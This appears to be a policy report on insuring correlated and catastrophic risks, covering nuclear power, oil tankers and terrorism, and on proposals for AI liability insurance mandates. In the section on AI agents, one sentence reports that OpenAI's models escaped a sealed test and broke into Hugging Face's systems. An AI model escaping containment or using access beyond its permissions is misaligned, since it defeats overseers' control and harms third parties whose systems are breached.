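Insurers also charge more when they are uncertain about a risk. *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing* (Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther, 2018) describes a survey that asked underwriters to price earthquake cover for a factory. They charged 1.43 to 1.77 times as much when the probability and size of the loss were uncertain as when both were well specified. A firm can reduce that surcharge only by giving the insurer better information, which may not exist for a new technology.

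### When one cause hits many policyholders

Insurers normally rely on good and bad luck averaging out across their customers. This works much less well for correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once from a common cause. Let s be the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, meaning roughly how far it tends to be from its average. Let n be the number of policies and r the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, of the average loss is:

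[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] ÷ n² = s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

The first term in the bracket on the left is the variation of the individual policies, and the second is the variation they share. Selling more policies shrinks 1/n towards zero but leaves r almost unchanged. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss as a percentage of s.

| Number of policies | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
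| 10 | 32% | 33% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 32% |

If the correlation between any two customers' losses is 0.1, an insurer with 1,000 customers is no better protected than one with ten customers whose losses are uncorrelated. Growing to a million customers would barely help.

Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year whether or not the losses are correlated. The standard deviation of that total is about $3 million if the losses are independent and $32 million if their correlation is 0.1. To survive a year three standard deviations worse than average, the insurer needs about $9 million of capital in the first case and $95 million in the second. If capital costs it 10 percent a year, each firm's premium has to rise from the $10,000 that covers expected losses to about $10,900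 in the first case and $19,500 in the second. Firms with correlated losses therefore pay almost twice as much, although each has the same chance of a loss.

Even $95 million of capital may be far too little. A correlation of about 0.1 could arise because all 1,000 firms use the same software. That software would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of failing everywhere at once, and unrelated accidents would make up the rest of each firm's 1 percent risk. A failure everywhere would cost $1 billion, and the insurer's capital and premiums would cover a little over a tenth of it.

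The software would have a 99 percent chance of running for ten years without a general failure, and during that time the claims would look unrelated. An insurer that assumed they were unrelated could charge little more than half as much as a prudent insurer, take its customers and appear well run. To prevent this, regulators would have to make insurers hold capital against a failure that has never happened.

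Insurers can also pass part of the risk to reinsurers, or refuse to cover losses from a shared cause. Refusing keeps the insurer solvent but leaves the victims to collect from the firms. Governments have intervened in insurance for nuclear power, oil shipping and terrorism when private insurers would not or could not cover the whole loss.

### Reactor owners who pay for one another's accidents

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, many people thought nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. The act makes reactor owners responsible for all damages that courts award the public for a nuclear accident, up to a limit. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences.

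Compensation for a nuclear accident comes in two layers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all. A 5 percent surcharge could bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion.

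The owners would pay for the second layer only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full assessment would take more than six years. This limit keeps owners from having to pay the full amount at once, but victims might have to wait for compensation.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The act would limit liability to $47.8 billion for a similar accident at three American reactors and to $16.3 billion for an accident at one. Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the act doesn't say where that money would come from. Victims couldn't claim on their own insurance, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

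The rules are looser for reactors under 100 megawatts, which include some of the new small designs. Their owners need at most $74 million of private insurance and don't contribute to the second layer. The federal government pays for harm above the private insurance, up to $560 million in total.

The first layer has worked as a way of paying victims. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total paid at about $71 million including legal costs, or about half of the $140 million of private cover available at the time. No accident has required payments from the second layer.

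Its effect on prevention is harder to judge. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that uses up the second layer. Each owner would then pay an average of $1.5 million a year per reactor in assessments, of which only $15,800 would be for accidents at that reactor. If the owner halved that reactor's risk, it would save $7,900 a year in assessments, and the owners of the other 94 would save about $740,000 in total. The assessments therefore give owners little reason to make their own reactors safer, but good reason to inspect other owners' reactors.

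After the Three Mile Island accident, American reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants with teams that include staff from other plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also began to require insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, now at least $1.06 billion per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, sells this cover. Its policyholders pay for one another's losses and can't switch to a less demanding insurer, so it has unusually good reasons to care about inspections.

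But peer inspection and the new insurance began while the regulator was tightening its own rules, and just after every owner had seen an accident destroy an expensive reactor, which gave them a strong reason to be careful even without any liability. A drop in accidents after 1979 would therefore not show which of these changes caused it.

Critics of the act say the liability limit subsidises nuclear power by sparing owners part of the cost of a severe accident. In Shavell's model, harm above the limit has no effect on how careful an owner is. But few owners could pay $90 billion even if the law required it, so the limit may weaken their incentives less than it seems. The shared assessments also raise far more than many owners could pay alone.

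The act goes further for companies that run the government's own nuclear facilities, letting the Department of Energy cover their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident. The prospect of paying damages therefore gives them no reason to be careful. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that this protection "supports nuclear safety practices and outcomes". Economic theory suggests that a promise to pay would reduce safety unless something else kept the companies careful. The law provides for fines, and for criminal penalties when the companies' employees or directors knowingly break safety rules. Any safety benefit is more likely to come from those penalties and government supervision than from the promise to pay.

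### Oil tankers and their hulls

In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon was wrecked off the Scilly Isles and spilled 119,000 tonnes of oil. Two years later, governments agreed on a treaty that makes tanker owners liable for oil pollution regardless of fault, with few exceptions. It requires ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil to be insured.

Under the current version, the largest tankers need cover of about $125 million. Companies that receive oil by sea contribute to international funds that raise the total available to about $280 million, or just over $1 billion in countries that have joined an additional fund. The United States has its own system. When the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the insurance and the fund together provided about €172 million, but Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.5 billion. So, as with nuclear power, other companies in the industry pay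 for part of what the insurance doesn't cover, and victims and governments may bear the rest.

ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* reports that the number of tanker spills of more than 7 tonnes has fallen by over 90 percent since the 1970s, even though ships now carry more oil. ITOPF is an advisory body that tanker owners fund through their insurers.

| Period | Spills of 7 tonnes or more | Oil lost (tonnes) | Share from the ten largest spills |
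|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 358 | 1,134,000 | 73% |
| 2000s | 181 | 196,000 | 75% |
| 2010s | 63 | 164,000 | 91% |
| 2020–2025 | 43 | 42,000 | 85% |

The number of spills is a better guide to safety than the amount of oil spilled. Between the 2000s and the 2010s, the number of spills fell by 65 percent, but the tonnage fell by only 16 percent because one tanker, the Sanchi, lost 113,000 tonnes in 2018. An insurer that looked only at the cost of claims could have missed most of the improvement.

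Even if insurance helped reduce oil spills, better ships did too. A double hull has a space between its outer and inner walls, so a rock or another ship can pierce the outer wall without releasing oil. The United States began requiring double hulls on new tankers in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill, and international rules soon followed. Single-hulled tankers disappeared gradually over the next two decades.

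The timing helps a little in separating the effects of compulsory insurance and double hulls. ITOPF's figures imply that tankers lost about 3.3 million tonnes of oil in the 1970s, and that the amount had fallen by about two-thirds by the 1990s. Most tankers still had single hulls in the 1990s, so double hulls can't explain much of that fall. Compulsory insurance, which took effect from 1975, might explain some of it, but navigation, crew training and other construction rules were changing too. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the number of spills fell by more than 80 percent as double hulls replaced single ones. Double hulls are the likelier cause of at least part of this later fall, because compulsory insurance was already long established, although the amounts required had risen.

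Researchers could better separate the effects of insurance and double hulls by counting accidents as well as spills. Insurance might lead owners to hire better crews, which should reduce collisions and groundings. A double hull does little to prevent a collision but makes it less likely to release oil. If collisions per voyage stayed the same while fewer of them caused spills, the hulls would explain most of the improvement. If collisions became rarer, insurance would be one possible cause, along with better navigation and stricter port inspections.

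ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics for 2024* credits the improvement to changes by the shipping industry and governments. That is probably right, but insurers and regulators may also have reinforced each other. A tanker owner who needed insurance to enter a port would have had a reason to obey the construction rules early if insurers made that a condition of cover, as they did for Michigan's fuel tanks. Totals of spilled oil can't show how often this happened.

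### Terrorism and the government's promise to pay

Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism without charging for it. The attacks of 11 September cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid about two-thirds of that, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from business policies.

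Before the September 11 attacks, according to Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther, O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards, insurers offered it only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million a year. Each dollar of cover now cost 276 times as much. If the new price had reflected only expected losses, it would have implied an attack on O'Hare about once every 22 years. The airport bought the policy because it couldn't operate without one.

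In 2002 Congress created a backstop for terrorism insurance, promising that the government would pay losses above what private insurers cover. The law mainly places requirements on insurers, which must offer terrorism cover to businesses. Businesses can decline it, except in workers' compensation, where state law makes it part of every policy.

The government pays only if the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays its own losses up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the covered kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest. Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in those premiums and an attack costs it $700 million. The insurer pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million, and the government pays the other $400 million. Unless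 the industry's losses are very large, the Treasury must recover 140 percent of the government's payment, or $560 million, through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country.

Neither insurers nor the government has to pay for insured losses above $100 billion in a year. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther estimate that a 10-ton truck bomb in central Chicago would cost about $37 billion and a small nuclear bomb in New York would cost $552 billion. Of the New York total, $160 billion would be for injured workers and their families, which employers must insure, and that part alone would exceed the limit. Congress would have to decide who paid for the losses above it.

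Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther also worked out who would ultimately pay for a $100 billion terrorist attack on New York, assuming half of the damaged property was insured against terrorism. Insurers would pay about $33 billion, taxpayers $31 billion and other businesses $6 billion through the surcharge. The remaining $30 billion would be uninsured. These figures use the 2015 rules. The Treasury must now recover more from policyholders, so taxpayers would pay less.

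The backstop does very little to reward security measures. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther conclude that it provides no incentive to reduce risk, because Congress concentrated on how insurers and the government would share losses. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, however well guarded the buildings they cover are. After an attack, businesses pay the surcharge at the same rate whatever their security, even if they had declined terrorism cover.

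Insurers pay the first part of any terrorism loss, so they could still give discounts for better security, but they charge little for terrorism cover. About 31 percent of insurers charge nothing extra for it, and the others charge about 2.6 percent of the policy's premium. At that rate, a business with a $100,000 premium pays about $2,600 for terrorism cover. A 20 percent discount would save it about $520 a year, too little to pay for a security guard.

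Most insurers manage terrorism risk by limiting how much they cover in particular areas, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The limits keep an insurer from covering so much on one street that a single bomb could bankrupt it, but they don't make the street safer.

Part of the difficulty comes from terrorism itself. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, contrasts it with fire and windstorm, where loss records showed which precautions worked and insurers reduced premiums for buildings that had them. A study by the research organisation RAND, summarised by Kuykendall (2014), found that history shows how bad a catastrophic attack could be but not how likely one is. Terrorists also adapt, and guards at one building may lead them to choose another, so even a well-designed discount could move the harm without preventing it.

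The backstop has made insurance easier to get. The share of commercial customers with terrorism cover rose from 27 percent in 2003 to about 60 percent in 2006, then stayed near that level. But no attack has triggered a government payment, so nobody knows how well the system would pay victims. Insurers collected about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, slightly more than the attacks of 2001 cost them.

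The arrangement also depends on Congress renewing it. When it lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had prepared in advance took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers*, a statement from Senator Crapo's office. Businesses lost their cover immediately and without notice. The current programme expires at the end of 2027. Both houses of Congress passed extensions in 2026, but the bills differ, according to Hemenway (2026) in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. If the backstop lapsed again, a business that can't operate without terrorism cover, as O'Hare couldn't in 2001, might have to close even though it had become no more dangerous.

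## AI insurance today, and the mandate that self-driving vehicles already face

Most American companies that use AI rely on ordinary business insurance to pay for any harm it does, and most of those policies don't mention AI. For *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND read the policies that insurers file with state regulators. Some insurers exclude AI losses and some expressly cover them, but the largest group has taken no position (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). Lawyers call this lack of a position "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI*).

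Someone injured by an AI system may well collect under a "silent" policy, which doesn't mention AI, though perhaps only after a dispute over its wording. But the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. A shop therefore pays the same premium whether or not it tests its chatbot. In Shavell's model, firms take the least care when they have full cover at a flat premium.

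Excluding AI from the policy has the opposite effect. The shop has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, which gives it a reason to be careful if it has much to lose. But the people harmed can collect no more than the shop owns.

### What the new exclusions remove

By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to a count by The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 property and liability insurers filed for such exclusions during the year.

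Many of them want to use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms most general liability insurers start from. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons notes that ISO defined the term broadly, as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code.

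*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three ISO forms that exclude some AI-related harms from businesses' insurance. For example, a shop's chatbot might tell one customer to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas, and tell another that a local plumber is a convicted thief. Form CG 40 47 would remove cover for both the poisoning and the defamation. CG 40 48 would remove cover only for the defamation and leave bodily injury insured. CG 35 08 applies to the insurance that businesses buy for their products and completed work, and removes cover for injury and property damage.

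It is less clear whether CG 40 47 would apply to a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian. The operator could argue that steering software doesn't create content, and the insurer could reply that steering commands are "responses". In Arizona, where robot operators must carry general liability cover for damage their robots cause, an operator that lost this argument might also have been breaking the law.

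The insurer W.R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for its specialty policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and CSIS points out that an allegation alone could remove cover. That could give injured people a reason to leave AI out of their lawsuits, since a defendant without insurance is harder to collect from. Insurers would then learn even less about the harm AI does.

Regulators have approved the exclusions, but nobody yet knows how many insurers are using them or how many businesses have lost cover. AIG obtained permission to use them but said it had no current plans to do so. ISO's forms appear in more than 80 percent of American property and liability policies, but Romanosky and Robinson had no data on how many insurers had adopted the AI exclusions. A lawyer told Jergler in July that the extent of adoption might not become clear until customers began renewing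 their policies.

A table cited by CSIS, adapted from work by the broker Aon, makes the gap in AI coverage look larger than it is. The table sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are covered and nine are partly covered, but a business needs only one policy to pay for a given loss. Injuries and property damage caused by AI defects were still insurable under general and product liability policies, unless the insurer added an exclusion.

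Insurers are also preparing for AI agents, which act with little human supervision. On 10 July 2026, ISO's parent company confirmed that ISO was drafting exclusions for such agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, security executives then advised companies to check how their cyber policies defined a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover the actions of a company's own AI agent.

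Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that policies that don't mention AI already cover much of the liability, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow the way cyber insurance grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may be right that businesses will be able to buy insurance. But cyber insurance reached that size without good evidence that it reduced break-ins, so a large market for AI insurance wouldn't show that deployers had become safer.

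### Policies written for AI

A few insurers already sell explicit AI cover, and their policies pay out under different conditions. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when a model performs worse than the insurer and customer agreed. Suppose Munich Re and a bank agree that the bank's mortgage-screening tool should make mistakes on no more than 2 percent of applications. If the tool makes mistakes on 300 of 10,000 applications, 100 more than agreed, the bank could claim even if no applicant had sued or noticed a mistake.

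Testudo, which launched in January 2026, sells insurance against lawsuits to medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. Its policies are "claims-made", which means they cover claims brought during the policy period. Because lawsuits trigger these policies, the insurer learns little from them about mistakes that victims never discover, such as a hiring system's unfair rejections.

Armilla sells cover for AI that underperforms or gives false information, and for regulatory violations. It offers up to $25 million per customer, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million. CFC instead added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing products in June 2026.

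Some of these insurers examine the AI before they cover it. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool that it insures, and Armilla requires continuing assessments of a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI, an approach closer to the questionnaires that worked poorly in cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes basing premiums partly on a system's test scores and safeguards.

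Insurers could use test scores to base premiums on a deployer's care before anyone gets hurt, as they used the age of fuel tanks in Michigan. But they don't yet know whether a chatbot that scores 95 percent on a test injures fewer people than one that scores 90 percent, and they may need many claims to find out.

Testing also works best when the customer controls the model. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) notes that AXA XL's generative AI cover is mainly for companies that develop or deploy their own models, and may not apply to companies that use a service such as ChatGPT. Most small deployers use such a service. They can't show an insurer how the developer trained the model, and the developer may change it during the policy term.

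Claims on these products are also weak evidence about safety, because the products are either too new or too selective. Armilla's standalone policies date from 2025 and Testudo's from 2026. Munich Re has sold AI cover for longer, but it tests models before insuring them, so it should have fewer claims even if its policies don't make anything safer. It could provide better evidence by publishing how the same models performed before and after it insured them, compared with models whose owners got a quote but didn't buy.

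### Developers' cover and deployers' contracts

The developers of the largest models have bought more insurance than Armilla's or Testudo's customers could, but far less than they might need. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and is paying from its own funds. According to CSIS, both companies have reportedly explored setting up their own insurers. Such insurers may add little to what the developers already have at stake.

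Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe deployers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a clinic pays $20,000 a year for a model, follows its bad advice and owes a patient $2 million, it could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. Developers promise to protect customers from some copyright claims, but not from claims for injury, discrimination or defamation.

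This makes insurance on deployers less likely to improve the model itself. The clinic's insurer would pay almost all of the $2 million and might raise the clinic's premium, but the developer would lose only $20,000. The clinic could switch to another developer, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies account for more than 80 percent of deployments. A patient might sue the developer directly, since a contract between the clinic and OpenAI wouldn't normally bind the patient.

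That concentration also creates correlated losses. The same report advises insurers to exclude risks they can't yet handle, such as failures at the company supplying the model. This would protect insurers from thousands of simultaneous claims, but it would also leave deployers without cover for the failures they can control least.

### Why insurers find generative AI difficult

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025. The table summarizes the assessment by Jia and colleagues.

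| Criterion | Problem with generative AI | Fails outright? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Systematic errors are hard to distinguish from chance | No |
| The largest possible loss is manageable | One fault can disrupt many businesses | Yes |
| The average loss is manageable | Misinformation and fines can be very expensive | Yes |
| Losses are frequent enough to predict | Insurers have little data so far | No |
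| Insurer and customer have similar information | Insurers struggle to verify how customers manage AI | Yes |
| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms | No |
| Limits are acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer much cover | No |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | AI can produce harmful or biased content | No |
| The law permits the cover | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing | No |

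CSIS lists loss frequency as one of the three failures in its key judgments, but lists average loss instead in its fuller discussion. The fuller discussion is correct, because the Geneva Association (2025) names maximum loss, average loss and information in its own summary. The Geneva Association expects that losses will become frequent enough to predict in the medium term. Jia and colleagues describe their ratings as "inherently subjective", so a failing rating is an expert opinion rather than a measurement.

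The evidence on average loss is weaker than it appears because it combines different kinds of risk. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false information with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and attributes both to AI confidently generating false content. But Anthropic's case concerned pirated books, and a $25 million loss in the same list came from criminals impersonating executives with a deepfake. An insurer covering an airline's chatbot doesn't face all of these risks, and it could estimate the average loss more easily if it sold separate cover for each.

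A mandate would solve part of the information problem by keeping safer deployers from opting out. Suppose half of deployers cause $10,000 of harm a year on average and the other half cause $30,000, and the insurer can't tell which is which. If it charges everyone $20,000, the safer deployers may decide not to buy, and the insurer then has to charge $30,000 to cover the rest. Economists call this adverse selection. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance, companies that used generative AI more often, or had suffered severe failures, were keener to insure, which hints at adverse selection.

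If all deployers had to buy insurance, the safer ones couldn't leave the market and the premium could stay at $20,000. But the mandate wouldn't help insurers tell which deployers were careful, so the safer ones would subsidise the more dangerous ones, and neither group could lower its premium by becoming safer.

Insurers acknowledge that they know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in London's insurance market in 2025 and warned that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, and that insurers often didn't know whether a customer used AI at all. In another survey, cited by *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. These results may be consistent,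 since "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", but underwriters who collect little information have no good reason to be confident in how their customers manage AI risk.

Narrower AI systems do better on Berliner's criteria. Jia and colleagues consider software that makes predictions or classifies data relatively insurable, because it does a defined job and its mistakes are easier to count. A law that applied to all AI deployers would therefore cover some risks that insurers could price fairly soon and others they might have to guess at for years.

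### What 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits show about deployers

Insurers could price AI cover better if they knew what usually goes wrong. Romanosky and Robinson examined 713 publicly reported incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Hinton reports that 599 of the incidents (84 percent) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of the lawsuits, 150 (60 percent) concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models.

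Neither result provides much evidence about companies that injure someone while using AI in their own work. Such companies "barely register in the data yet", according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). At most 114 of the incidents and 99 of the lawsuits fell outside those two main groups, and many of those may not have involved deployers either.

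This could mean deployers rarely hurt anyone, but there are other explanations. Journalists notice a fake video of a politician more readily than a bad recommendation in a clinic, and a company can settle a complaint before it becomes a lawsuit. Other counts are much higher. Wolfe Research estimated that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025 alone, according to CSIS. An insurer that relied only on the 249 cases could badly underestimate how often its customers would be sued.

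Insurers who relied on court records would also misjudge which harms are common. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares recorded AI incidents with the opinions of US federal courts. About 29 percent of the opinions concerned intellectual property, but the closest category made up only 0.2 percent of incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26 percent of incidents and had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15 percent of incidents, while about 5 percent of the opinions dealt with similar subjects.

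Part of the mismatch comes from looking at federal opinions, because many personal injury cases go to state courts and a case that settles early may never produce an opinion. A premium based on a deployer's lawsuits could also be a poor guide to its safety. A company could have a clean legal record because its AI harms nobody, or because the people it harms don't know it or can't afford to sue.

### Compulsory cover for driverless cars

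Driverless cars avoid many of these problems. The victim of a crash usually knows which vehicle was involved, and insurers have decades of data on what road injuries cost. One software fault could still affect a whole fleet, but insurers can estimate most other losses much better than they can for a chatbot.

California has required financial cover since its first law on driverless cars in 2012. A manufacturer must show that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests its cars on public roads, and must maintain the same amount when it puts them into public use. The rules allow a manufacturer to use its own funds instead of insurance, in which case it has no insurer to inspect its cars or charge more for dangerous ones.

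The $5 million would not have covered Cruise's reported settlement of at least $8 million after its San Francisco crash. General Motors, which owned Cruise, could afford the difference. A start-up might not have been able to, especially if the same fault had injured several people before anyone stopped the fleet.

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Drivers already had to have insurance, but without the Act, a person hit by a self-driving car might have had to prove that its software was defective.

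This makes compensation quicker and simpler, but its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer then recovers the cost from the manufacturer. If the insurer recovers the full cost, the manufacturer has a reason to fix the software. But if proving the fault would cost £100,000 and the claim was for £20,000, the insurer will probably raise premiums instead. Car owners would then pay for a fault they couldn't repair.

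The Act handles owners' carelessness better. If an owner fails to install an update that they know, or should know, is critical to safety, the policy can exclude the owner's own injuries. The insurer must still compensate an injured pedestrian, but may be able to recover that money from the owner. This gives the owner a reason to install the update without leaving the pedestrian to collect from the owner, as an ordinary exclusion would.

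### Why few claims don't show that the mandate worked

The best-known claims data come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and Swiss Re, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had about 78 for property damage and about 26 for injuries over the same distance.

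The cars probably injured fewer people than human drivers would have, although Waymo helped write the study and it measured claims rather than injuries. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and people hit by a well-known company's car have good reason to claim.

But the human drivers also lived in places with compulsory car insurance, so the study doesn't compare drivers who had to insure with drivers who didn't. The difference must come mostly from something else. Likely causes are that the software doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, and that Waymo chooses where its cars operate and maintains them itself.

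Economic theory also gives little reason to credit the mandate with improving safety, since the theory predicts the largest effect on firms with few assets. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, could easily pay a $5 million judgment, and would lose far more if a serious crash led regulators to stop Waymo's service. Cruise faced the same insurance requirement in California, which didn't prevent its 2023 crash or the flaw that made the crash worse.

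The mandate may have more effect on smaller companies. A company that can neither raise $5 million nor persuade an insurer to cover it can't legally test its cars in California, so any crashes it would have caused are missing from the data. Nobody can tell from Waymo's record how many companies the mandate kept out, or whether they would have been dangerous.

Comparing states with different insurance requirements wouldn't easily settle the question either. A company usually develops one set of driving software for all the cities it serves, so if California's rule made it more careful, its cars in Phoenix would become safer too. Researchers would learn more by comparing small companies before and after they had to insure, and checking whether their insurers demanded changes to the cars or charged less for safer ones.

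## Proposals for an insurance mandate on AI, tested against the evidence

Arizona and California already require financial cover for delivery robots and driverless cars. Proposals to extend such a requirement to other AI systems differ most in who would have to buy the insurance. The European Parliament wanted businesses that operate risky systems to buy it, while the best-developed American proposals would require it of the few companies that train the largest models.

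### Who would have to insure

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI liable regardless of fault and require them to carry liability insurance. Operators included deployers, so the proposal came close to a general mandate on deployers. The Commission did not take up the insurance requirement. The AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022 would only have made it easier for victims to prove their case, and the Commission withdrew that proposal in July 2025, according to CSIS. The EU extended its product liability rules to software in 2024, which gives victims a company to sue but does not ensure that the company can pay.

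Weil would put the mandate on developers. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, and the insurers would judge how safe each developer was. A policy would cover the whole company for a year, and the insurer would reassess it after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. Weil limits the requirement to losses that private insurers could pay, which he calls the "insurable layer". He accepts that premiums would barely reflect rarer and larger disasters, so he would also keep government oversight of those disasters and make insurers publish their risk assessments.

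Trout's proposals focus on catastrophes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes a rule modeled on nuclear power, under which the developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault and up to a cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would have to insure that liability. In 2025 Trout suggested a minimum of about $2 billion in cover, from a financially strong insurer that could not exclude dangers such as attacks on critical infrastructure. For risks too large for any private insurer, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure them and charge developers a fee for each large training run.

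Trout also considered a broad mandate that would include deployers, with limits of around $100 million, and predicted that it would do little for safety. Trout expected insurers to spend little on each of their many small customers and to exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and expected the largest AI companies to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

Evidence from Michigan's fuel tanks suggests that insurance can make even small customers safer when insurers can check the main precautions cheaply. A broad AI mandate might therefore make delivery robots safer but do little to make chatbots safer.

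### Alternatives that don't require insurance

CSIS recommends improving the insurance market before Congress considers paying for catastrophes. It proposes a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary failures voluntarily and confidentially, as American pilots report near misses in return for some protection from enforcement, but would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Insurers could use the database to learn how often deployers' systems fail, which they can't learn from lawsuits.

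The federal government would then prepare a layered backstop. CSIS cites a sketch from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* in which private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund pays the next tens of billions, and the government pays for losses beyond that. CSIS would wait for the loss data before settling the details.

CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed this idea, funded the CSIS paper. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require such verification for the largest developers. According to BillTrack50, licensed verifiers would regularly assess whether a developer was doing enough to prevent catastrophes, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom stresses that verifiers would compete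 and that the government could revoke their licences.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that the Connecticut and Ohio versions of the proposal bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. This only partly answers Weil, because a verifier that owns no shares still wants the developer to hire it again. An insurer has its own money at stake, but it also wants to keep its customers, which is why cyber insurers kept their security checks light. Weil's argument is strongest when losses come soon enough to make leniency unprofitable for the insurer.

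Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the deployer should pay.

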